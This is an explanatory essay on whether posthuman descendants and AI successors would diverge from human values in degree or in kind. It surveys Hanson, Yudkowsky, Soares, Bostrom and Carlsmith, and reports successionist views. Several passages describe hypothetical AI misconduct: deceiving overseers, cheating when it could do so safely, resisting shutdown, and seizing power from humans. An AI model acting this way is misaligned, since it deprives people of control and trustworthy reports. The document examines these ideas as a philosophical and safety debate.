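# Do posthuman descendants and AI successors diverge from human values in degree or in kind?

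## What is being compared, and what "degree" and "kind" could mean

Many writers on the far future expect that humans as they are now will not always control it. Control might pass to humanity's remote descendants or to artificial minds that people built. Either could want things that people alive today would find strange or repellent. Writers on AI disagree about how similar the two prospects are. Some hold that AI would only speed up or enlarge a change in values that was coming anyway, so the two cases differ in degree. Others hold that the values of AI systems could be foreign in a way that no human descendants' values could be, so the cases differ in kind.

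This section compares two hypothetical civilisations a hundred thousand years from now. One descends from humans. Parents raised children, the children altered their own bodies and brains, and after enough generations nobody resembled a person of 2026 in body, habits or loyalties. The other descends from AI systems that companies trained in the 2020s and 2030s. Those systems designed their own replacements, the replacements did the same, and humans lost control early. A visitor from the present might well dislike both, but would they have more reason to fear the AI civilisation's goals?

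The economist Robin Hanson put almost this question to several guests in a series of recorded conversations. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased the conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson told the AI researcher Katja Grace that human values have changed a great deal and will go on changing without AI. So he asked whether she worried about the speed of the change, or whether she thought AI would make a qualitative difference to the changes.

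### Values, drift and the two populations

An agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake, not only as a means, and would act to bring about. Grace, for example, would not mind coming to enjoy some other vegetable instead of broccoli, but she would mind losing the underlying wish to eat food she enjoys. The distinction is harder to draw in practice. Hanson replied that people often cannot tell whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to profit, and Grace agreed. This uncertainty about what present humans value makes any measure of value divergence, meaning how far a later population's values are from those of present humans, uncertain too.

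Value drift is change in a population's values over generations that better reasoning or information did not cause. A commenter on *Value Deathism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that earlier generations, who condemned lending at interest, might have changed their minds had they seen how loans work in a modern economy. That kind of change is not drift, because it follows from reflection, the process by which an agent would revise its values if it knew more and thought longer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point about Aristotle and slavery in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. If a patient explanation of why slavery is wrong would have persuaded Aristotle, then abolition was what he would have wanted on reflection, but if nothing would have persuaded him, the world's values drifted away from his.

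Posthuman descendants are beings who differ greatly from present humans but come from them through an unbroken chain of birth, upbringing or modification. AI successors are artificial minds, not copied from human brains, that take over most control of the future. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) draws much the same boundary, separating transformed humans, who enhance themselves, upload their minds or merge with machines, from systems built from scratch that displace people as an invasive species displaces the natives of an island.

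Not everyone accepts that vocabulary. Hanson's short 2012 comment on the book chapter "Intelligence Explosion" applied the word "descendants" to machines and biological offspring alike. A reply posted under an online copy objected that one could also call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus a "child" without owing it what we owe our children. On that view, calling machines "descendants" assumes a likeness to biological offspring that needs an argument. For the same reason, "descendants" on its own refers here only to the human line.

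A brain emulation, which is a digital copy of a particular person's brain running on a computer, is hard to classify. It counts as a posthuman descendant under the definition above because it comes from a human by modification, but it is also software, like an AI system. Another commenter on Hanson's reply gave a reason for grouping emulations with humans. An emulation starts with the values of the person it copies, whereas the builders of an AI system have to find a way to give it values, which is known as the value-loading problem.

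Hybrids of human and machine are harder to classify, because they descend from both. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected the boundary to disappear. He imagined "ex-humans", people who give up their legal standing and leave Earth to rebuild themselves as they please. They would live in space beside "ex-companies", automated firms that have lost their parent businesses. In his account, the differences in their origins fade as the two trade designs. He wrote that humanity will have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

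The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, doubts that hybrids will matter much. He notes that people have not merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and argues that merging with an AI would mean rewiring the brain until it was unclear whose brain it was. He adds that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but after that the human added nothing. If the same holds for work in general, the human and AI lines will stay distinct enough to compare. The comparison applies mainly to the early period if Moravec is right, because the two lines will later mix so much that a mind's origin no longer predicts what it wants.

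### Range, process and outcome

A difference of degree means that both populations move along the same scale by the same kinds of process, though one may go further or faster. People use "difference in kind" for separate claims about range, process and outcome.

The range claim is about each lineage's reachable region, the set of values it could come to hold given where it starts and how it changes. Grace took this position in her conversation with Hanson, suggesting that AI could have any values at all while humans could not, possibly because humans are particular biological creatures. Writers who share her view often appeal to the size of the space of possible minds. A difference in range does not settle which values either population will hold, and an AI lineage with a vast reachable region might still stay close to its starting values.

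The process claim is about how values pass from one generation to the next. Human parents pass theirs on by birth and upbringing, while engineers install an AI system's values, or try to, by training it. *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, another online essay, contrasts two kinds of process. In one, humans evolve from chimps, as the essay loosely puts it. In the other, chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The essay stipulates that the llamas are good, so the objection to them must rest on how they came to inherit the planet rather than on their values.

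The outcome claim is about what the future would be worth by present human standards. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives its best-known statement in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he writes that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.) Here the difference in kind is a threshold between futures that may be better or worse and futures that are close to worthless.

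The threshold need not run between humans and AI systems; it could separate some AI futures from others. Alexander describes two that fall on opposite sides. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments and make art that a present human could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the other, an AI that wants only paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, and no conscious being remains. Alexander at first thought an unbridgeable gap in values divided people who welcome AI successors from people who dread them. On reflection, he could imagine himself on either side, depending on which future came about.

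A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Carlsmith asks readers to suppose that human values, with no AI involved, would drift until future people were like the paperclip-maker relative to us and built a world we would consider worthless. Someone who believed this, and expected the same of AI, would have to reject the outcome claim, because both futures end below the threshold. They could still believe that training a network and raising a child are different kinds of process.

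Carlsmith also separates two fears that discussions of AI tend to combine. One is that AI systems are more likely than future humans to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property. The other is that they would pursue values that leave the future nearly worthless. Either could be true without the other. A population might take power by murder and then build something present people would admire, or it might harm no humans and fill the rest of the galaxy with nothing of interest. The outcome claim concerns the second fear. The first matters too, but a person could answer the question about values without answering whether AI systems would be more violent.

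Concluding that values will diverge "only in degree" also doesn't settle how anyone should feel about it. *Value Deathism* quotes Hanson as calling it "ok (if not ideal)" for later generations to depart from what we value, much as we have departed from what earlier generations valued. The post replies that sudden and gradual change carry the same risk, since either way the future ends up serving someone else's values, and that the loss is real even if nobody can prevent it. Hanson and his critic both decline to treat gradual change as a special case, yet Hanson is fairly relaxed about the future and his critic is appalled by it.

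### Where the dispute came from

The idea of AI systems as offspring goes back at least to Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which described a "postbiological" world in which "artificial progeny" have usurped humanity. Moravec called the change a genetic takeover. Culture already passes a growing body of information from one generation to the next outside the genes, and once machines can maintain and improve themselves, that culture can evolve without human biology. Moravec did not regard this as a disaster and wrote that what awaits is not oblivion.

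Twenty years later Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The exchanges that they and colleagues later collected as a book were largely about speed, and in particular about whether a single AI might "foom", or improve itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. Several posts were about brain emulations. The disagreement about values became explicit in January 2009 with Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*. In the comments, Hanson wrote that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this "grand conclusion". He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values at all. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate only because we judge it by the values it gave us.

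The dispute took its lasting form in Hanson's 2012 comment on a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in the anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*, about the dangers of machines that surpass humans. Hanson quoted a passage from the chapter and replaced its references to machines and AI with "descendants", to suggest that their worry was an old one about later generations. He returned to the theme after the arrival of ChatGPT. At the end of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson (2023) noted that most people who answered him worried far more about AI with the wrong values than about humans with the wrong values. They presumed that such humans would still share much more of what they cared about, but in his view they could not say much about why. The argument has continued since, and Hanson (2025) replied to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with *If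 Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on the day the book came out in September 2025.

Outside these circles the dispute is better known through a falling-out between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. In 2015 Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told the story under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, and said the insult was the reason OpenAI exists. He also testified that Page thought human extinction would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, given in a case he brought. His own position has become harder to interpret. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*,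 quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, so many readers took Musk to be endorsing the replacement of humans.

The view attributed to Page is now called successionism and has some followers. It holds that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel described its adherents in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), after attending an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor". Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended. Samuel traces part of the movement to effective accelerationism, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Verdon says it "has no particular allegiance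 to the biological substrate".

The people Samuel met had different reasons for their calm. Dan Faggella, who organised the symposium, made a claim about outcome. He argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that AI might carry it further than humans can. A researcher from a large AI company made a claim about process, in which training on human text takes the place of birth and upbringing. He said he could accept human extinction because AI systems had been trained on human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Others wanted humans to merge with AI or to enhance themselves.

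Torres objects that the label "successionism" hides how many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successors but still want posthumans to supplant the present species. A related term, "handoverism", is the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI control of its future. A handover need not end in extinction, and some people accept the idea reluctantly. An employee of a large AI lab told Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote, so her figure is best treated as an impression. Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns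 that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

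## The case that descendants and AI successors differ only in degree

Robin Hanson has made the most developed case that posthuman descendants and AI successors differ only in degree. He makes it across blog posts, magazine essays and recorded conversations, mostly from 2023. A blog post from May 2023 states nearly all of his four-premise argument, and the other sources supply the missing steps.

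1. Human values have already changed greatly, and reasoning had little to do with it. Hanson, in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), credits reason with "only a modest influence" on past changes.
2. Human values will keep changing, and nothing obvious limits how far they can go. Hanson wrote this in *On Value Drift*, an earlier post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and he expects new technology to add to the change.
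3. Companies will build early AI systems to fill roles that humans fill now, so those systems will share many human traits. Hanson argues this in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023).
4. Early AI systems will help to build later ones and will pass on many of these traits. This premise comes from another of his magazine essays, Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023).
5. Therefore both lineages start close to present human values and end up far away from them.

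Hanson's argument allows AI successors and posthumans to end up with different values, and at different distances from ours. An AI lineage could diverge ten times as far as a human one and the difference would still be one of degree, provided that both started with similar values and changed through similar processes. So the argument depends heavily on where AI systems start and how they change, and less on how far they end up from us.

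### Human values without AI

Hanson tried out his claims about human change in 2023 conversations with guests including Katja Grace, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Lantz edited and compressed these three conversations in his paraphrase, so the wording is mostly his.

Grace doubted that human values had changed so much. She suggested that instrumental values come and go while a core set, such as experiencing happiness, persists. Hanson replied that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us. Mowshowitz accepted that values had changed but thought most people from the past would endorse the changes on reflection. Someone who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons, for example, would be fine with stopping once they learned those reasons no longer held. Hanson answered that most people don't see their attitudes to marriage, war or death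 as practical, and that argument seldom changes them. Instead, he said, the world changes and people go along with it. Mowshowitz protested that this was not true of him.

If Hanson is right about argument, most of this change counts as drift, and past change gives us no reason to hope that our values will lead to our descendants' values by steps we would approve of.

In *On Value Drift*, Hanson likened the trend in values to a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a direction unrelated to the one before. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked how many dimensions the walk has. A random walk along a line keeps returning to its starting point, but one in many dimensions will probably never return. Values vary in many ways, so the reader's point strengthens Hanson's if values move at random. But random walks are slow, because the typical distance from the start grows with the square root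 of the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps takes a population only ten times as far. A lineage with no limit on its drift could therefore stay fairly close to its original values for a long time, unless the steps became larger or more frequent.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at rates roughly matching technological and economic change, and that those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three assumptions hold, our descendants will soon have very different values, even without advanced AI. They would be "unaligned" in the sense that people now apply to machines, and some of them might arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today. Without the predicted acceleration, values would still diverge, but too late to affect anyone now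 living.

New technology could also change people's beliefs, attitudes and values more directly. Hanson's examples are mind-reading, social media and genetic engineering. He told Aaronson that even a world with only brain emulations would grow strange, again with no obvious limit.

He thinks these human descendants might hide their intentions from older generations and then take their property or even their lives. Even peaceful descendants would gather more wealth and push their elders out of positions of power. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that anyone who expects AI systems to be far less aligned than human descendants must think those descendants are far less likely than AI to kill earlier generations, however fast their culture changes, and he asks readers how sure they are of that.

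Some of Hanson's own remarks fit badly with unlimited value drift. In one talk, according to notes in the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, he distinguished the fixed values that anchor choice in decision theory from what people usually mean by "values". The everyday word often covers things that change more easily, such as a faction's positions or the symbols a group coordinates around. If most of the historical change was in things like these, it is weaker evidence that what people want for its own sake can change without limit.

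Hanson also told Aaronson that laughter, love, law, markets and language exist for functional reasons, so some version of each should survive. His book *The Age of Em* predicts in detail how emulations would live and what they would value, and a reader on Overcoming Bias argued that such predictions are possible only if human psychology or future circumstances constrain values quite tightly. Both points are compatible with the claim that the two lineages differ only in degree, and may even support it, since a society of AI systems might need law and markets for the same reasons a human society does. But they cast doubt on the claim that either lineage's values will end up very far from ours.

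### Where AI systems start, and what they pass on

Hanson's claim about early AI systems is mainly economic. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Grace that making AI systems act as if they have our values is the best way to make them successful products. He compared this to raising children. Adults put children in situations that pressure them to act as if they share the adults' values, and the children eventually acquire those values. He saw no reason why the same wouldn't happen with AI.

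Hanson also argues in Quillette that firms and their customers roughly choose the values that show in an AI system's actions. They see how it behaves in ordinary use, test it in unusual situations, and suffer most of the harm when it misbehaves, so they have good reason to look for faults. Hanson grants that a system designed to think roughly like a human won't think exactly like one, and that it might behave oddly in unfamiliar situations or deceive people when it could get away with it. He says the same of human employees, which is why employers test and monitor them too.

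Grace was not convinced that acting as if one has a value leads to having it. Hanson said that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars* because we made it care. Grace replied that it can briefly pretend to care. Hanson then turned to later systems, which he expects to have real values and experiences and to continue human quarrels such as Plato versus Aristotle.

Readers of Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* disagreed about the comparison between AI and children. One wrote that child-rearing works because the brain's structure and rules of growth constrain what a child learns. An AI system with a different structure could have the same upbringing and turn out quite different. Another answered that Hanson doesn't need the comparison, because imitation of humans seems to be working for language models and may keep working for later systems, since companies are under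 pressure to make sure it does. This is a better defence than the comparison with children because people can test it against the behaviour of actual systems, which could show it to be false.

A reader of Hanson's May 2023 post raised the more basic objection that Hanson assumes future AI systems will have values, beliefs and styles of thought, while many of the people he argues with imagine something closer to grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves without thinking. Under the definition of values used here, a relentless optimiser could have values without any inner life. The lack of inner life is still a worry, and Grace shared it. She said that a process that made a number go up, with nobody there to enjoy it, seemed bad to her. Hanson suggested that customers would pay at least 5 per cent more for AI assistants, chauffeurs and cooks that have experiences.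 Grace thought customers might prefer ones that don't.

Hanson's argument that later AI systems will inherit human features from earlier ones relies on an unusually broad idea of a gene. In Quillette, he counts as "genes" any parts of a person that code for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least the last ten thousand years. People are now giving AI systems tendencies to express and value things like awe, laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. When those systems help to build better ones, he argues, they will tend to pass on the same features. Hanson claims only a tendency, so each generation of systems could lose something that the previous one had.

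Hanson expects the values of AI systems to drift along with those of humans while AI systems make up a minority of the economy, and to keep drifting, with less human influence, after they come to dominate it. He expects their origins to still matter, and predicts that our AI descendants will differ from the AI systems of an alien civilisation as much as we differ from the aliens who built them. When he told Mowshowitz that our AI systems would surely resemble us more than alien ones would, Mowshowitz said that they might not if we botched the job. Mowshowitz later summed up Hanson's view as alignment being easy in the short run and impossible in the long run, and Hanson agreed.

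According to that summary, Hanson complained to Aaronson that people compare the most alien far-future AI systems they can imagine with present humans. It would be fairer to compare early AI systems with present humans, and late AI systems with humans of the same distant period. Hanson said that to fear AI in particular, a person has to believe that AI values would leave the bounds of what we find reasonable, while some core of human nature would keep our descendants within those bounds whatever their technology or culture. Aaronson thought it didn't help much to talk about random points in a space of values, because nobody knows how to weigh one region of the space against another. In his view, what matters is which values the AI systems we are likely to build will have.

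### "If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?"

Hanson returned to the asymmetry in September 2025, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He begins by paraphrasing their argument. Even if we know that natural selection or training produced a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in new circumstances. It would have been very hard to predict, for instance, that evolution would produce creatures that like ice cream, the artificial sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception. Similarly, people who train an AI system today can't predict what it will want once it is much more powerful. Achieving most of the things it could want would involve killing us, so it will kill us. On Hanson's account, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that happy minds, and minds that embody value in any other way, are rare among the minds that selection or training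 could produce, so a future that belongs to AI systems would contain little of value.

Hanson objects that these arguments "prove way too much" because nothing in them is specific to machines. Selection and training, in the broad sense that includes upbringing and culture, will also shape human descendants. He asks readers to divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", in any way they like. By the same reasoning, the big group will kill the small one, because it will be much more powerful and we can't predict what it will want later. We would have to stop every such group from existing. And since neither group would be happy or embody any value by then, it is hard to see why anyone should mind. Hanson thinks an argument with these consequences must contain a mistake.

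Hanson considers two reasons to treat human descendants differently from AI successors. The first is that AI might change faster. He replies that cultural change should be fast too, and that he isn't sure why clock time should matter. The second is that human desires are much less pliable than those of AI systems. Hanson sees much less difference, because culture makes people quite pliable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think changes in human values are minor because they regard culture as minor compared with DNA.

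He then lists three strong claims in their case that he thinks people can reasonably doubt:

- Joy and happiness are very rare among possible minds. Hanson thinks they are likely to be common.
- A mind's past selection or training allows no predictions at all about what it will want.
- All influence over AI systems has to come early, and after that people lose it. Hanson thinks there might instead be a long period in which people react to varying behaviour and reward some of it.

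The claim about prediction is stronger than what Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have written. In the passages Hanson quotes, they deny that there will be a "simple, predictable relationship" between what programmers intend and what an AI ends up wanting, and they call its mature preferences "practically impossible to predict". Someone could accept both statements and still think that training gives a few rough clues about those preferences.

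When Vasco Grilo reposted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, two readers argued about how good such clues might be. Falk Lieder thought the taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gives animals crude detectors for things that help them survive, and new stimuli that resemble those things also trigger the detectors. If so, researchers might be able to foresee similar failures in AI systems. Erich Grunewald replied that this explains sweeteners and contraception but not the peacock's tail, and that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism from natural selection. Grunewald's examples support Yudkowsky and Soares on unpredictability, but give less support to the idea that unpredictable wants are worthless, since many people think poetry is one of the better things humans do. Yudkowsky could repeat his 2009 reply to Hanson, that we judge evolution's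 results by values evolution gave us.

The argument proves too much only if its conclusion about human descendants is absurd, and Hanson's earlier writing makes it less so. He had already said that our descendants might become strange without limit, deceive older generations, or kill them. A reader who accepted all that could decide that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about AI and, to a lesser extent, about distant posthumans too.

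Yudkowsky and Soares can also reject the comparison. They predict an alien mind with a psychology "almost absolutely different" from anything that humans evolved and then developed through culture. A human child starts with a human brain, among adults who already hold human values, so each generation modifies the values it inherits. On their account, an AI system does not start from those values. Hanson can resist this only by insisting that AI systems will start close to us. His review therefore depends on the economic argument he made two years earlier, for which it adds little evidence.

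### Carlsmith's reconstruction

Carlsmith separates the fear of violence from the fear of a nearly worthless future, and uses this distinction to examine Hanson's case. Hanson denies that AI systems give more cause for either fear than future humans do, and attributes the extra fear of AI to partiality towards our own side. Carlsmith divides this denial into two claims, that future AI systems will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people assume.

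Either claim could support the conclusion on its own. Suppose a worried reader places posthuman values 10 units from our own on an imaginary scale, and AI values 100 units away. Hanson could close the gap by persuading this reader that AI values will also be about 10 units away, or that posthuman values will be 100 units away. He could also win part of each argument and bring both figures to 50.

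A reader who accepts only the claim about humans has reason to fear both descendants and AI successors, whereas accepting the claim about AI allows them to relax about both. Carlsmith thinks that Hanson's picture of human drift, if true, gives people who care about the future a reason to exert more control over it. They could do this without locking in today's values, by leaving room for changes they would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith also doubts the picture, because he suspects that Hanson overestimates how much the present would horrify the ancient Greeks on reflection.

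Equal distances wouldn't make the two futures equally good, either. Two populations might both be 50 units from human values, in different directions, and only one might have anything like friendship or music. As Carlsmith reads him, Hanson expects even unrestrained competition to produce a complex and varied world that keeps some legacies of the present. Carlsmith asks whether a diverse ecosystem of different office supplies would be much better than a universe of paperclips, and whether we would care about the legacies that survived.

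Carlsmith objects mainly to the claim about AI. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that people will train AI systems to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that those systems will have values relevantly like ours. An AI bookkeeper might keep honest accounts because it cares about honesty, because honest accounts earned high scores in training, or because its owners would switch it off if they caught it cheating. The employer gets the same accounts in each case, and a difference in the system's values would show only when it could cheat safely.

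Hanson's view of human society makes this objection harder to answer. He thinks law and competition, more than goodwill, keep the peace among people and large organisations, and he told Aaronson that a firm can usually find employees willing to do whatever is profitable. If incentives explain most good behaviour, good behaviour is poor evidence of good values, in machines as much as in people. Hanson can therefore argue from incentives that AI systems will behave well while the incentives last, but he can't also use that behaviour as strong evidence that they share our values.

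The incentives might not last. Carlsmith says Hanson takes too much for granted in expecting the laws that protect humans to keep working once AI systems hold most of the hard power. A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by arguing that AI systems might not act as a bloc. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else in a fight, but they don't see themselves as a group and have little to gain from uniting. AI systems with different interests might be just as divided, and a conspirator among them would risk exposure with each new recruit. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a violent takeover, but it has less bearing on what AI systems would do with the future if they came to own most of it legally.

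### What Hanson concedes

In *On Value Drift*, Hanson accepts that an AI system not based on a human brain could in principle have any possible values. He adds that in practice, in the shorter run, such systems will take on social roles near humans, including roles that humans once filled.

This supports much of his critics' argument about the range of values each lineage could reach. If an AI lineage can reach every possible set of values, a human lineage can match it only by being able to reach every set too. Hanson sees no obvious limit to human drift, but a population could drift for ever and still be unable to reach some sets of values. He told Grace that a civilisation devoted to paperclips was a "cartoonish extreme" which no evolutionary setting would promote. That claim is about what is likely to happen to either lineage, so it doesn't change the difference in what each could reach.

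Hanson also accepts that some AI futures would be bad by his own standards. Mowshowitz asked how bad things would have to get before Hanson wished people had never built AI. Hanson found such judgements very hard to make, but said vast uniformity would be pretty disappointing. He thinks the present universe already looks like that, and he hopes for something better.

His assurance about human roles covers the shorter term, when AI systems still work beside people and sell them services. Once AI systems run most of the economy and design their own replacements, he relies on inheritance to keep something of us in them, but he has already granted that they could in principle come to want anything.

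## The case that AI goals can come from a far wider space

Hanson grants that an AI system could hold any set of values but plays this possibility down, while his critics base their case on it. They argue that human descendants inherit and modify one kind of mind, whereas an AI system need not resemble that mind in any respect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, have developed the argument most fully. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied its best-known premise.

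### The space of possible minds

In 2008 Yudkowsky drew a diagram of "mind design space", in which every point is a possible mind. All humans fit into one tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot holds transhumans, who might be much smarter than us but would still be people in a sense we recognise. A larger region around that holds posthumans, meaning everything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the space contains minds in general, including AI systems too odd to count even as posthuman.

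Yudkowsky drew human minds as a small dot in the space of possible minds because humans reproduce sexually. Each child receives a mixture of two parents' genes, so a complex organ that depends on many genes will form reliably only if nearly everyone carries them. People therefore share the main machinery and differ in details. The LessWrong entry on *mind design space* points out that we can safely assume a lot about a complete stranger, such as that they speak a language and feel happiness, sadness and anger. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem far apart to us because we judge by the human range, but their brains would look almost the same under a microscope.

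Yudkowsky also claimed that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least share some very old molecular machinery. A reader replied that life on Earth is made from the same parts, but that the same parts, like Lego bricks, can make very different things. The reader still agreed that the space of possible minds is very large. Bostrom similarly concedes in a footnote that small visible differences between brains can have profound effects on how they work. Shared parts are therefore only rough evidence of shared values, even among humans.

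The comparison with AI successors should also use the posthuman region rather than the dot, because that is where remote descendants of humans belong. Yudkowsky drew that region much larger than the dot, but his diagram has no scale, so even a reader who accepts every boundary on it can't tell whether posthumans could reach a thousandth of the sphere or most of it.

Yudkowsky drew the map mainly to warn against generalising about AI. He considered only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, of which there are roughly two to the power of a trillion. A claim about all of them therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. His warning also applies to the pessimistic claim that every possible AI would ruin the future, which on his reasoning is almost certainly false.

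*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) tries to describe the space more formally. It treats all minds as software and proves that there are infinitely many. That result can't settle how the human and AI regions compare, because there might also be infinitely many minds that humans could become.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The thesis rejects the idea that intelligence leads all minds to the same values, which would make a large space of minds less worrying. If that idea were true, a civilisation of very clever machines might work out what is worth wanting, much as it would work out the laws of physics.

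Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculating the digits of pi for ever. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He accepts that some combinations of intelligence and goals may not work. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

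One objection is that such a mind would be irrational, however good it was at counting. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would accept great suffering on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan his life with perfect skill.

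He gives the same answer to people who believe in objective moral facts. Even if anyone who fully understood those facts would feel moved to act on them, an AI system might be superb at planning but lack a faculty that full moral understanding requires. To refute the thesis, a moral realist has to show that any system with that planning ability would also have that faculty.

In Lantz's paraphrase, Scott Aaronson told Hanson that he struggled to imagine something both smart enough to take over the world and uninteresting, though he allowed that this might be his own inadequacy. Soares offers a thought experiment that may help, in which a time machine performs a random series of actions and resets the world unless the universe ends up full of paperclips. The machine never plans or learns, but the one history it doesn't reset will contain paperclip factories and whatever defences kept people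 from shutting them down. Soares accepts that nobody could build the machine, but the thought experiment shows that something can steer the world very effectively with no inner life. It is weaker evidence about systems that do learn and plan, because they might become interesting by doing so.

The orthogonality thesis applies to all possible agents, including posthumans, so it does not by itself separate humans from AI. It gives no reason to expect that descendants who made themselves far more intelligent would become kinder, and it removes one ground for optimism about both lineages. To show that the two differ, the critics need a claim about what each lineage starts with.

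### What descendants inherit

Human descendants start with a human brain and modify it. Even radical genetic engineering would begin with a creature that already gets hungry, forms attachments and minds being hurt. An AI system does not have to share any of these traits, unless its builders copied it from a brain.

Bostrom argues that an AI's motives could be less like ours than an alien's. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

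Katja Grace relied on the same contrast when she suggested to Hanson that biology limits what humans can want. Hanson replied that humans are highly plastic and called this the main lesson of anthropology. But the anthropological evidence comes only from cultures of people with ordinary human brains. Grace could accept that such brains can support many ways of life, and the evidence can't show that they could support any values at all.

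Zvi Mowshowitz drew a hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. In the conversations Lantz paraphrased, he said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He thought he could say the same of most past human civilisations and attributed this to specific features of biological humans. If he is right, human values have varied a great deal within a range he finds broadly acceptable, though his sample includes no one with a redesigned brain.

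In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest how the brain might have produced empathy, an important human value. Their example is a person who winces on seeing someone else drop a rock on their toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and brains are hard to predict. But each of them had a brain much like everyone else's, so they could use it as a model and imagine being the other person. This imagining was never fully separate from their own feelings, so another person's pain hurt them a little. They think something like this lies behind empathy, though they expect the true history to be more complicated.

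An AI system in training can't take that shortcut, because it doesn't begin with a humanlike brain to use as a model or a nervous system that signals pain. It has to learn about humans as things unlike itself, and it may become very good at predicting when people hurt without feeling any pain in response. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which has no blood because engineers power it differently from the way evolution powered human arms.

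Yudkowsky and Soares doubt for the same reason that people could raise an AI like a child, as did one of Grace's readers. Even evolved aliens might never have developed general kindness. If they learned to calculate how closely they were related before they began to live in large groups, for instance, they might never have needed a feeling of kinship that could extend to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders. They still think kindness is much more likely to appear in an alien society than in an AI system.

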